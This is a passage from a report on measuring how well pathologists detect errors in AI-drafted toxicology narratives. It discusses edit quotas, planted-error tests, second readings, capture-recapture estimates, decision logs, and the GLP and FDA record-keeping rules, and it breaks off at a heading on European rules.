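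### Does labelling a draft as AI-written change how people edit it?

If reviewers' edits depended on who they thought had written the draft, edit rates would also reflect attitudes to AI. Hazra and colleagues tested whether this happens with 297 people recruited online who had a background in computer science, most of them students. Each edited three research paper abstracts, which were either the published, human-written versions or versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Only some participants were told which kind they had. Participants earned a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their edited abstracts, chosen at random.

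| Abstract written by | Average edit distance in characters, source not given | Average edit distance in characters, source given |
|---|---|---|
| People | 310 | 248 |
| GPT-4o | 245 | 211 |

Participants edited the AI's abstracts less than the human ones when they didn't know the source (p = 0.03). When the AI text was labelled, they edited it by 34 fewer characters on average, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.18). Hazra and colleagues conclude that disclosure led to more extensive edits of AI text, which contradicts their own averages. Labelling reduced edits to human text by more (p = 0.045), but this result is weaker than its p-value suggests because the test treated the three abstracts from each participant as if three different people had edited them.

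The label did not make the edited AI abstracts worse. Reviewers accepted 77% of them when the participant had known the source and 71% when the participant had not, a difference that could again be due to chance (p = 0.08). One of the six participants interviewed said, "I still double check anything from AI". Someone who does this could still make few edits, because checking alters the text only when it leads to a change.

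The experiment measured how people polish prose for a reviewer, not how many factual errors they catch. A study pathologist would also normally know that a draft came from an AI. Experience may matter too, because when the source was hidden, participants with doctorates edited AI abstracts more than human ones, while everyone else did the reverse. A laboratory shouldn't count on an "AI-generated" label to make its pathologists edit more, and if they did, it would still have to find out what they had changed.

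### Why an edit quota would produce style edits

A laboratory worried about rubber-stamping might require pathologists to change a minimum share of each draft, say 15% of passages. If 2% of passages contain a material error, a perfect reviewer would correct two passages in 100 and then have to change 13 others that contain none. The quickest way to meet the requirement is to reword sentences. Replacing "occurred" with "was present" takes seconds, while checking a sentence against the necrosis table takes longer and usually turns up nothing to change.

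The quota would also burden the careful reviewer more than the careless one. With those drafts, the careful reviewer in the table edits 6.7% of passages and would need about eight more edits per 100 passages to comply, while the careless reviewer edits 12.2% and would need about three more. Rewording passages to meet the quota would catch no additional errors and would leave both reviewers less time for checking. It could also introduce errors, for example by changing "consistent with an adaptive response" to "an adaptive response".

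Requiring substantive edits instead would be worse, because a pathologist with a correct draft could comply only by changing facts or interpretations that were right. If a laboratory applied Rajpoot and colleagues' success measure to individual pathologists, the resulting target for high acceptance would discourage them from correcting errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance on automated decisions (EDPS, 2025) defines meaningful human oversight as active involvement that improves the decisions, as opposed to a procedural formality, and rewording to meet a quota would be such a formality.

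No study of edit quotas for AI drafts appears to exist. The nearest evidence comes from Sarti and colleagues, who highlighted possible errors in the texts that some translators edited. Translators working into Italian edited 12–16% of characters with highlights and 5% without, while those working into Dutch edited 9–11% with highlights and 14% without. There were only three translators for each language and type of highlighting, so individual habits may explain some of these differences. Highlighting made little difference to overall quality, but translators who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of the critical errors that the researchers had planted. Most of the highlighting methods marked a majority of those errors, so the translators had particular phrases to check, whereas a quota would not show a pathologist where to look.

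## Measuring error detection with planted errors and second readings

To measure how well a pathologist checks drafts, a laboratory has to compare the pathologist's work with the right answer. One way is to plant known errors in drafts and estimate the detection rate from the share that the pathologist corrects. The other is to have a second person check passages the pathologist has approved against the study data, which gives an estimate of how many errors are left.

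A laboratory can also combine the two results. If e is the share of draft passages with a material error and d is the detection rate, then

share of signed passages with an error = e(1 − d)

Suppose that a pathologist catches 70% of planted errors and that a second reader finds errors in 3% of signed passages. If planted errors are about as hard to find as the AI's own, the drafts had errors in about 10% of passages (0.03 / 0.30). This is the value of e, which can't be calculated from an edit rate.

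### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted text. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it.

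Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians handled each of the four errors inadequately, and only one physician corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

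Physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. They sent about 67% with the error still in place, so they must have edited another 22–32% without correcting it. The error therefore survived in 39–49% of the faulty drafts they edited, so an edit was not reliable evidence that a physician had checked the message.

The experiment had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it measured detection, not automation bias. Some of the physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. They also needed medical knowledge to spot the errors, whereas a study pathologist can check many statements against a table. In ordinary use, doctors can and often do ignore a bad draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three hospital pilots in which staff initially used only 12–20% of the drafts they were offered.

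### Known errors in other kinds of work

Doctors do much better when their task is to find errors. Gertz and colleagues put omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions into 200 radiology reports. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. These figures measure proofreading, so a laboratory can't use them to determine how many errors a pathologist notices while trying to finish a report.

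Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested conditions closer to ordinary reporting in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. One radiologist and two residents each reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from a standard template for half of them and from a simulated AI draft for the other half. The researchers had added one to three errors to the drafts for half the cases. The signed reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with AI drafts and 0.38 with templates, a difference that could be due to chance. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with AI drafts.

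Acosta and colleagues do not report how many of the planted errors the readers caught, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Thirty signed reports with an average of 0.27 errors each contain about eight errors. If half of the 30 drafts were faulty, the drafts contained at least 15 errors, so the readers probably removed about half of the planted errors or more. This assumes that the planted errors were serious enough for the assessor to count any that remained. The readers could see the scans, and the software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. Three readers are too few to show that AI drafts are safe, and four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

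In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. They seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, so a reviewer who notices an error may still not act on it.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which academic peer reviewers did far worse. Only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted.

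Detection rates from 1% to 89% vary too widely for a toxicology laboratory to predict its own rate from them. Nobody appears to have published a planted-error test of AI-drafted pathology narratives or regulatory summaries, so a laboratory would have to run one.

### Designing a test for toxicology narratives

The table shows five types of error that a laboratory could plant, using the rat study. The correct NOAEL is 10 mg/kg/day.

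| Type of error | Planted version | NOAEL in the draft (mg/kg/day) | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose group | Necrosis "occurred only at 100 mg/kg/day" | 30 | Compare the sentence with the table |
| Wrong grade | Necrosis is "marked" instead of "minimal" | 10 | Compare the sentence with the recorded grades |
| Omitted finding | No mention of necrosis | 100 | Look for each row of the table in the text |
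| Wrong judgement of adversity | Necrosis is "adaptive" | 100 | Judge the finding afresh |
| Invented reference | A non-existent paper shows that this necrosis occurs only in rats | 10 | Look up the paper |

Whoever plants the errors has to make the draft's conclusion consistent with each one. If they delete the necrosis sentence but leave the NOAEL at 10, the draft contradicts itself, and a reader can find the problem without opening the table. Two pathologists who aren't taking part in the study should confirm that each error is material and that no reasonable colleague would defend the false version. Calling the liver-cell enlargement adverse would be a poor planted error, because some pathologists would agree with it.

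Planting errors that are hard enough to detect takes practice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and found his first set far too easy. He made later sets harder partly by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best AI system caught 71 of the final 100 errors. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. A test made up only of false statements would therefore probably overstate how well reviewers detect errors.

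Five pathologists could each review eight narratives, four with one planted error and four with none, for a total of 20 errors. The laboratory should prepare a faulty and a clean version of each narrative and randomly assign one to each pathologist. The clean versions show how often pathologists change correct statements. Without them, a pathologist who rewrote every conclusion might seem excellent at finding errors.

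Some planted errors should be in routine descriptions and others in the sentences that support the NOAEL. If every error were in the last paragraph, pathologists would soon learn to read that paragraph first. The laboratory should report results for the two groups of errors separately.

The laboratory should score the test on the approved text, not on whether the pathologist edited the passage or wrote a comment. It also needs a rule for partial corrections. If a pathologist restores the two rats with necrosis at 30 mg/kg/day but leaves the NOAEL at 30, the error should count as missed because the conclusion is still wrong.

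### How much 20 planted errors can show

If the pathologists correct 14 of the 20 errors, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85% by Wilson's method for proportions. The pathologists could therefore plausibly be missing anywhere from about one in seven errors to about half of them.

Planting four times as many errors would halve the width of the interval, which runs from 59% to 79% when 56 of 80 are corrected. Results for a single type of error are much less certain. If the test includes four omissions and the pathologists find two, the interval is 15% to 85%. The interval is the same for an individual pathologist who finds two errors out of four, so a test of this size can be used to estimate a laboratory's overall detection rate but not to rank its staff.

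Even these intervals are too narrow if the misses cluster. They are calculated as if the 20 errors were independent trials, but one hurried pathologist might miss all four of theirs. A laboratory that wants a more reliable figure should add pathologists and narratives rather than put more errors into the same few drafts.

### Re-reading approved passages

A second reading measures how many of the AI's own errors get past the reviewer, which planted errors can't measure. A reader who did not review the draft takes a random sample of approved passages and compares each one with the tables and the records for individual animals.

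As with the audits of drafts described earlier, a clean sample doesn't rule out errors. If n passages contain no errors, the highest error rate that is still plausible is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, an error-free sample would occur less than 5% of the time. *Large Language Models in Information Synthesis*, from the toxicology consultancy ScitoVation, gives the example of 60 passages, for which the limit is 4.9%. A signed narrative of 100 passages could therefore still contain about five errors. A limit below 1% requires 299 passages without an error.

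A random sample also contains few of the passages that matter most. If five of every 100 sentences support the NOAEL, a sample of 60 will include about three. The laboratory should sample those sentences separately or re-read all of them.

The definition of an error can change the result more than anything else. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 AI-written notes of medical consultations that no clinician had corrected. One AI model looked for errors and set aside the unimportant ones. The same model and a second one then tried to refute each remaining error, and a third model settled their disagreements. Under the study's strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. One of the refuting models then reconsidered 1,295 suspected errors under a more lenient standard. It confirmed 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict standard,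 although the notes and evidence were the same.

Human readers may be more consistent than that, but a laboratory that loosened its definition of a material error between two audits could still mistake the change for a decline in its pathologists' work. It should write down that definition, with examples, before the second reading starts.

Second readers miss errors too, so re-reading can make a detection rate look higher than it is. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, describe this problem in laboratories that screen cervical smears for abnormal cells. Most American laboratories estimated their detection rate by re-reading slides that the first reader had passed as normal, and reported rates well above 95%. Large blinded studies found that the true rate was around 80%. The re-readers found only about 30% of the mildest abnormalities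 that the first readers had missed, and none of the more serious ones.

The remedy is to measure the second reader's detection rate as well, and to divide by it:

corrected error rate = error rate found by the second reader / second reader's detection rate

If a second reader finds errors in 2% of signed passages but catches only half of the errors, the true rate is about 4%. A laboratory can estimate the second reader's detection rate by planting errors in their copies.

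Renshaw and colleagues also tested whether a simpler measure, the share of smears a screener called abnormal, could stand in for that screener's detection rate. This share resembles an edit rate. Over eight months in which the laboratory caught 85% of abnormal smears, the two measures were closely correlated (0.83). In the next eight months, when it caught 88%, the correlation fell to 0.28. They argue that a good laboratory makes too few mistakes to have much effect on the share called abnormal. The correlations are based on only 11 and 15 screeners, so neither is precise, but an edit rate could also become less useful as reviewers improve.

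Second readings can also show that a review works. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two readers who check the same text separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

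Suppose that reader A finds 12 errors in a set of narratives, reader B finds 10, and eight are on both lists. B found eight of A's 12 errors, which suggests that B finds about two-thirds of all errors. B's 10 errors should then be two-thirds of the total, so the total is about 15:

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Together the readers found 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so about one remains.

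The formula assumes that B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. This is doubtful if both readers worked from the same AI draft, because a smooth and coherent falsehood may get past both. Suppose the narratives contained another 10 errors that neither reader would have noticed. The counts would still be 12, 10 and 8, and the estimate would still be 15, but the true total would be 25.

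An experiment with cancer slides shows how strongly misses can overlap. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined biopsies of the larynx with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. They missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings of cancerous slides. The AI had also missed it in 19 of those 35, and those 19 readings came from six slides. Some of these slides were difficult in themselves, but pathologists had recognised the cancer in four of the six when they worked without the AI.

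The estimate improves if one reader never sees the draft. That reader could list the findings and work out the NOAEL from the tables and records, and only then compare the list with the signed narrative. A peer reviewer's corrections usually wouldn't count as an independent reading, because the peer reviewer starts from the study pathologist's text. Even independent readers tend to find the same easy errors, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. If the readers divide the work, the estimate will be too high instead. For example, if A concentrates on numbers and B on references, and only two errors are on both lists, the formula gives 60.

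### Keeping false statements out of live studies

Planting an error in a live GLP study would be dangerous. If the pathologist missed it and nobody removed it, a false NOAEL could reach a regulator and affect the dose given to volunteers. A laboratory could have a second person keep a list of the errors and restore the correct text before signature, but the pathologist would then have to approve the restored passages again. Earlier versions of the file might also contain statements the laboratory knew were false when it wrote them.

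Using retired studies avoids this. The laboratory copies the data from a completed study into a separate system, generates a new draft and plants the errors in it. Nobody signs this report or sends it to a regulator. The test ends when the pathologist approves the text, and the organiser can immediately show them which errors they missed.

The drawback of using an old study is that the pathologist won't remember it as they would a live one. They have no memory of the tissues if the study was a colleague's, and they may remember the NOAEL if it was their own. A reasonable compromise is to use a colleague's study and have the pathologist read the target-organ slides and record the findings before seeing the draft. This takes longer but is much closer to the real sequence of work.

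### Artificial errors and suspicious reviewers

Planted errors may differ from the ones AI systems make. Litvak spread his errors evenly across categories and acknowledges that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. If omissions make up half of an AI system's errors but only a fifth of the planted ones, the overall detection rate will be misleading.

A laboratory can reduce this problem by collecting errors from its own audited drafts and planting copies of them in other studies. If it has too few, it can generate more. *ReXErr* (2024) describes a method for generating plausible errors in chest X-ray reports, of the kinds that both people and AI models make. The laboratory can then weight the detection rate for each type of error by how often the AI makes it. If pathologists catch 80% of planted false statements and 40% of planted omissions, and the AI's own errors are split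 evenly between the two, the expected detection rate is 60%.

People who know they are being tested may also check more carefully. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, largely avoided this problem in a breast-screening service. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They gave the mammograms fictitious names and numbers and kept the results out of the official records. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one.

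A toxicology laboratory could hardly disguise a retired 13-week study as a current one, because its pathologists know which studies they are working on. It can instead tell them that some retired studies contain planted errors, without saying which. Because the pathologists know there may be errors, their detection rate will probably be higher than in daily work. A poor result is therefore strong evidence of a problem. A good result is weaker evidence that they check live drafts equally well, which only a second reading of signed reports can confirm.

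### Rare errors are easier to miss

The experiments with AI advice described earlier could not show whether people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Research on visual search suggests that they do. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

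Evans and colleagues found a similar effect in experts. Even with the test cases added, only about 1% of the screening service's mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed. The setting also changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, but radiologists would presumably try harder when they believe the patients are real.

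Training may not protect against the low prevalence effect. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when targets made up half of the comparisons. Forensic trainees and novices did not differ significantly.

One explanation is that people who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. A pathologist used to accurate narratives might similarly assume a discrepancy is their own misreading. But nobody seems to have tested whether the effect is as large when people compare a sentence with a table, which is a different task from searching an image.

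If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, most planted-error tests overestimate the share they catch in practice. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) in Biro and colleagues' study contained errors. In one of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of AI-drafted replies to cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death, and newer systems probably make such errors less often. Physicians might therefore miss more than two-thirds of the serious errors in their daily work.

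A toxicology laboratory can't solve this by making planted errors as rare as real ones. If 1% of its drafts contained a material error, a test with 20 planted errors would need 2,000 narratives to match that rate. Half of the 40 narratives proposed above contain errors, so the laboratory should treat the detection rate as an upper limit and check it against second readings of live reports.

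## Decision logs and the records that the rules require

Planted errors and second readings show how many errors a pathologist misses, but not why. Someone who signs the faulty rat paragraph may never have opened the necrosis table, or may have opened it and read the wrong row. A decision log can help distinguish the two because it records, with timestamps, what the AI proposed and what the reviewer opened, changed and approved. Laboratories already keep some of this information to satisfy regulators, but the rules mostly protect data from tampering and have little to do with whether anyone read a draft.

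### What a log should contain

The table uses the rat study to show what a useful log would hold.

| Log entry | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI draft, exactly as generated | The paragraph with a NOAEL of 30 mg/kg/day | Calculating the edit rate |
| Model version, instructions and input data | The necrosis row as the model received it | Tracing an error to the model or to an earlier step |
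| Sources the draft cites | Liver summary table | Checking whether the source supports the sentence |
| Sources the reviewer opened | Summary table opened at 14:06, individual animal records not opened | Finding out what the reviewer could have compared |
| Time spent on each passage | Necrosis sentence on screen for 9 seconds | Finding passages the reviewer had no time to check |
| Each edit, with its author and reason | Study pathologist changed "30" to "10" because two rats were missing | Identifying substantive edits and who made them |
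| Approvals | Study pathologist approved the liver section at 14:11 | Establishing which version each person accepted |

The stored draft is the most important entry, because nobody can calculate an edit rate without it. A laboratory can't count on regenerating the draft later, because a language model may produce different text from the same input and the vendor may have replaced the model. The laboratory should also keep rejected drafts. Otherwise, corrections that the pathologist made by asking for a new draft will be missing from the log.

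The input data matter because an error in the draft may come from a step before the model. If that step dropped the two rats with necrosis at 30 mg/kg/day, the model correctly described the data it received, and a better model would make the same error.

If a pathologist has to justify every edit but can accept a passage with one click, the log makes accepting easier than editing. A short menu of reasons ("wrong number", "missing finding", "interpretation", "wording") reduces the extra work, and an auditor can check a sample of the answers.

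### A narrative approved in three minutes

Suppose a log shows that a pathologist opened a 2,400-word narrative at 16:40 and approved it without edits at 16:43. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the narrative takes ten minutes to read. Reading all of it in three minutes would require 800 words a minute and leave no time to look anything up.

The auditor first has to rule out that the pathologist read the draft elsewhere, such as in an earlier session or on paper. If the pathologist didn't, the log is proof that they approved the text without checking all of it.

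The log doesn't prove that the pathologist checked nothing. If the narrative has 100 sentences of equal length and five of them support the NOAEL, those five take half a minute to read. The pathologist would have had 30 seconds left to check each one, which is tight but possible for someone who knows the study well. If the log also shows that they opened no tables, they could only have compared the sentences with their memory or a printout. The log also doesn't prove that the report is wrong, since the draft may have been correct.

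Ten minutes is also a very lenient threshold because it allows time only to read the narrative, not to check it. If 40 of the 100 sentences contain a count or a grade that takes 30 seconds to look up, checking adds 20 minutes. A 12-minute session would pass the threshold but leave only two minutes for the 40 look-ups. A laboratory could set a better threshold by timing pathologists who have been told to check every statement in a narrative of similar length.

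Review times have already been used as evidence in a public dispute. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had checked treatments and diagnoses against a list and flagged mismatches, which doctors could reject in batches. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, that it sped up payments to doctors, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the refusals were wrong.

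An average of 1.2 seconds leaves no time to open a patient's file, so the doctors can't have considered most of these cases individually. Many of the refusals could still have been correct under the terms of the insurance, so the figure is only weak evidence about whether the doctors were right.

### Long sessions and opened sources

A very short session can rule out a full check, but a long one can't confirm it, because the pathologist may have left the draft open during lunch or spent an hour polishing the prose. Software can subtract periods without mouse or keyboard activity, but it would then also subtract the most careful checking, such as when the pathologist goes back to the microscope to look at the two rats' livers again.

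Records of which sources a pathologist opened are ambiguous too. A pathologist may open the liver table to check the enlargement counts and never look at the necrosis row. Another may check the necrosis row on a printout, without opening any source on the screen. Logs of time spent on each passage are also approximate, because several sentences are on the screen at once.

Studies of hospital logs have the same difficulty. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) used health-record logs to study 75 healthcare professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. An AI system drafted replies to patients' messages, and staff could start from the draft or write their own. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the study covered more than 55,000 messages,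 and staff chose "Start with Draft" for 19.4% of the drafts they saw. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined the model's instructions.

The log recorded whether people started with the draft but not what the draft contributed, so the 19.4% is neither an edit rate nor a rate of acceptance without change. Someone who clicked "Start with Draft" may have rewritten every word, and someone who declined may have read the draft first and followed its advice.

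Staff took a median of 331 seconds when they started from a draft and 355 when they wrote from scratch. But they chose when to use a draft, and may have done so for the easier messages. The system also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. NYU Tandon notes that the time staff spent reviewing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the time saved.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians in San Diego, found that access to AI drafts was associated with longer reading times and longer replies, but no change in the time spent replying. The physicians may have spent the extra reading time checking the drafts carefully, or they may just have had more text to read.

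### How to audit the logs

Since each signal has innocent explanations, an auditor should look for passages where several occur together. A reasonable rule is to flag a narrative if the pathologist spent less than two minutes on the sentences that support the NOAEL, opened no data source and made no substantive edit to those sentences. Edits elsewhere in the narrative shouldn't count, because a pathologist who corrected a kidney weight may still have skipped the necrosis findings.

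Software can apply such a rule to every log, but only a person can find out whether the approved text is right. Suppose a laboratory signs 60 narratives in a year and the rule flags 12. A second reader checks the NOAEL sentences in all 12 and in a random 12 of the other 48. The reader finds an error in three of the flagged narratives and in one of the others. That one error came from a quarter of the unflagged narratives, so it stands for about four among all 48:

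estimated faulty narratives = 3 + 1 × (48 / 12) = 7 of 60, or 12%

Dividing the four errors found by the 24 narratives checked would give an error rate of 17%, which is too high because flagged narratives make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the total. The calculation also suggests that more of the faulty reports were unflagged (four) than flagged (three), so a laboratory that re-read only flagged reports would miss most of the faulty ones. The estimate is rough because one error in 12 is consistent with a true rate between about 1.5% and 35%.

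To test whether its signals predict whether pathologists catch errors, a laboratory can log a trial with planted errors. Opening the relevant table is an informative signal if pathologists who opened it caught 80% of the errors and those who didn't caught 30%. If both groups caught about half, the laboratory should drop that signal from its rule.

### Whether a laboratory has to keep the AI draft

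None of this is possible if the laboratory deletes the draft, which the rules for drug studies in the United States probably allow. FDA's *Records and Reports*, a comparison of three sets of GLP rules, includes the relevant text of Part 58, the FDA's GLP regulation. Part 58 requires a laboratory to keep all raw data, documentation, protocols and final reports, and most specimens, but it doesn't mention drafts.

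The closest precedent concerns the pathologist's own notes. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), which revised Part 58, explains that notes made at the microscope are not raw data. They change as the pathologist refines the diagnosis, and they aren't needed to reconstruct the study, because a second pathologist can re-examine the stored slides. Only the signed and dated pathology report counts as raw data for the microscopic findings.

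An AI draft is even further from raw data, since it doesn't record anyone's observations. It would be odd to require a laboratory to keep that draft while letting the pathologist throw away their own notes.

Part 58 could also be read as requiring laboratories to keep drafts. It requires them to keep "documentation" and to have archives for "interim and final reports", and a draft could arguably be either. The 1987 reasoning also fits AI drafts badly. Another pathologist can verify the necrosis from stored slides, but can't tell from them that software proposed a NOAEL of 30 and the pathologist accepted it, a problem the FDA had no reason to consider in 1987. It still seems more likely that Part 58 doesn't require keeping drafts, so a laboratory that wants to measure edit rates should require it in its own procedures.

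The equivalent US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule for industrial chemicals goes further and requires laboratories to keep correspondence and other documents about the interpretation and evaluation of data. A draft that proposes a NOAEL fits that description well. A contract laboratory that tests both drugs and industrial chemicals might find it simplest to keep every draft.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes GLP principles that many countries apply. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the OECD expects laboratories to keep correspondence between the study pathologist and the peer reviewer about any difference that might affect the study's conclusions, such as the NOAEL. FDA also recommends keeping records of communications about differences of opinion in peer review. These provisions therefore call for a record if a peer reviewer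 persuades the study pathologist to change the NOAEL from 30 to 10, but not if the pathologist makes the same change alone while editing an AI draft.

A laboratory that keeps drafts could retain them for as long as it must keep the study's other records. For a study supporting an IND, this is at least five years after the results are submitted to the FDA.

### Signatures, audit trails and validation

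Part 58 requires the final report to include a signed and dated report from each scientist involved. In its 1987 revision, FDA rejected a suggestion to allow combined reports from several disciplines because they would obscure who was accountable for what. By the same logic, a study pathologist is accountable for every sentence of the pathology report, including those that software wrote.

The signature also has to come before the final report is assembled. Contract Pharma, a trade magazine, reported that the FDA had cited at least three contract laboratories within a year for building final reports from scientists' unsigned drafts. A system that put an AI-drafted narrative into the final report before the pathologist signed it would risk the same criticism.

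After the study director signs the final report, any correction needs a signed amendment that identifies the changed part and gives the reason. The rules therefore require a better record of errors found after signing than of errors found before.

The final report must also describe the "transformations, calculations, or operations performed on the data". A step that passed only statistically significant findings to the model would arguably be such an operation. Disclosing this step would give the peer reviewer a reason to look for findings like the necrosis in the two rats.

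Another FDA regulation, Part 11, covers electronic records that the agency's other rules require. Its section *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires secure, time-stamped audit trails of actions that create, modify or delete a record. A change must not hide the earlier information. The laboratory has to keep the trail as long as the record and let the FDA inspect it.

Such a trail could show that the pathologist changed 30 to 10 at 14:09. Part 11 doesn't require a reason for the change, and it doesn't mention viewing or reading time, so a laboratory can comply without recording whether anyone opened the necrosis table. Part 58 requires a reason for a change to recorded data. But FDA said in 1987 that the part's provision on direct data input by computer doesn't cover later processing such as tabulation, and a narrative is written after tabulation.

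The audit trail also depends on how the AI text enters the record. If the drafting system saves its output under its own name as the first version of the document, the trail can preserve every later change. If the pathologist pastes the text in from another program, the trail will begin with the finished paragraph and list the pathologist as its author, so an auditor would see text entered all at once, with no record of edits.

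OECD's *Application of GLP Principles to Computerised Systems* (2016) covers any system used in GLP work, including those that process and report data. The laboratory has to validate the system before using it by showing that it meets specifications set in advance. How much testing this takes depends on the risk. A laboratory can test whether a drafting system includes every finding from the summary table in the text, but it is much harder to test whether the interpretation is sound. The laboratory also has to control changes throughout the system's life, so it needs to know which model version produced each draft.

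The OECD also has a document on data integrity. The industry association ISPE published comments on what appears to be its 2020 draft. They quote a sentence saying that systems should always keep full audit trails that show all changes to the data without obscuring the original. One commenter found the word "full" unclear. A laboratory with an AI drafting system would have the same question, because the sentence is about changes to data and it is unclear whether text proposed by the AI counts as data.

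### Does the FDA's guidance on AI cover a narrative?

FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI that produces information or data about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI that companies use for efficiency, such as for "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", but only if the use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

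A company could argue that an AI-drafted narrative falls outside the rules. The pathologist has already recorded the findings, the software only puts them into prose, and the pathologist corrects and signs the result. On this view, the software saves writing time and doesn't affect the study's results.

The argument for including the narrative seems stronger the more the narrative interprets the findings. The FDA treats the signed pathology report as raw data, so the narrative is part of the study's results, not just a later description of them for a submission. The NOAEL in the rat study's draft is also new information, because the pathologist had not necessarily chosen one before the software proposed it. If the pathologist signs a report that gives the NOAEL as 30 instead of 10, the result is unreliable and volunteers may receive too high a dose. AutoIND, described earlier, is closer to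 the example in the exclusion because it summarises finished study reports for an IND, although a wrong NOAEL there could also affect safety.

It is partly circular to rely on the pathologist's review to bring the narrative within the exclusion. The review prevents an effect on reliability only if it catches the errors, and a laboratory that has never measured its detection rate can't show that its review does so. FDA advises companies that are unsure whether the guidance covers their use to ask the agency early.

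If the guidance applies, the company would follow seven steps: define the question (what is the NOAEL?), define the AI's role in answering it, assess the risk, plan tests, carry them out, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate. The FDA judges risk by how much the AI's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A pathologist's independent reading of the slides would reduce the AI's influence, but merely signing the report would not. Detection rates from planted errors would be useful evidence here.

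The guidance isn't binding and wouldn't be even in final form. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called it a draft in June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. The guidance's future is uncertain. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left, though the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency's AI efforts. Later documents may be harder to find because FDA (2026) has begun replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under a presidential order.

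The FDA uses its own language model, Elsa, for tasks such as summarising reports. If a pathologist misses an error in an AI-drafted narrative, the error could reach the FDA's reviewer in a summary generated by Elsa.

### European and international rules

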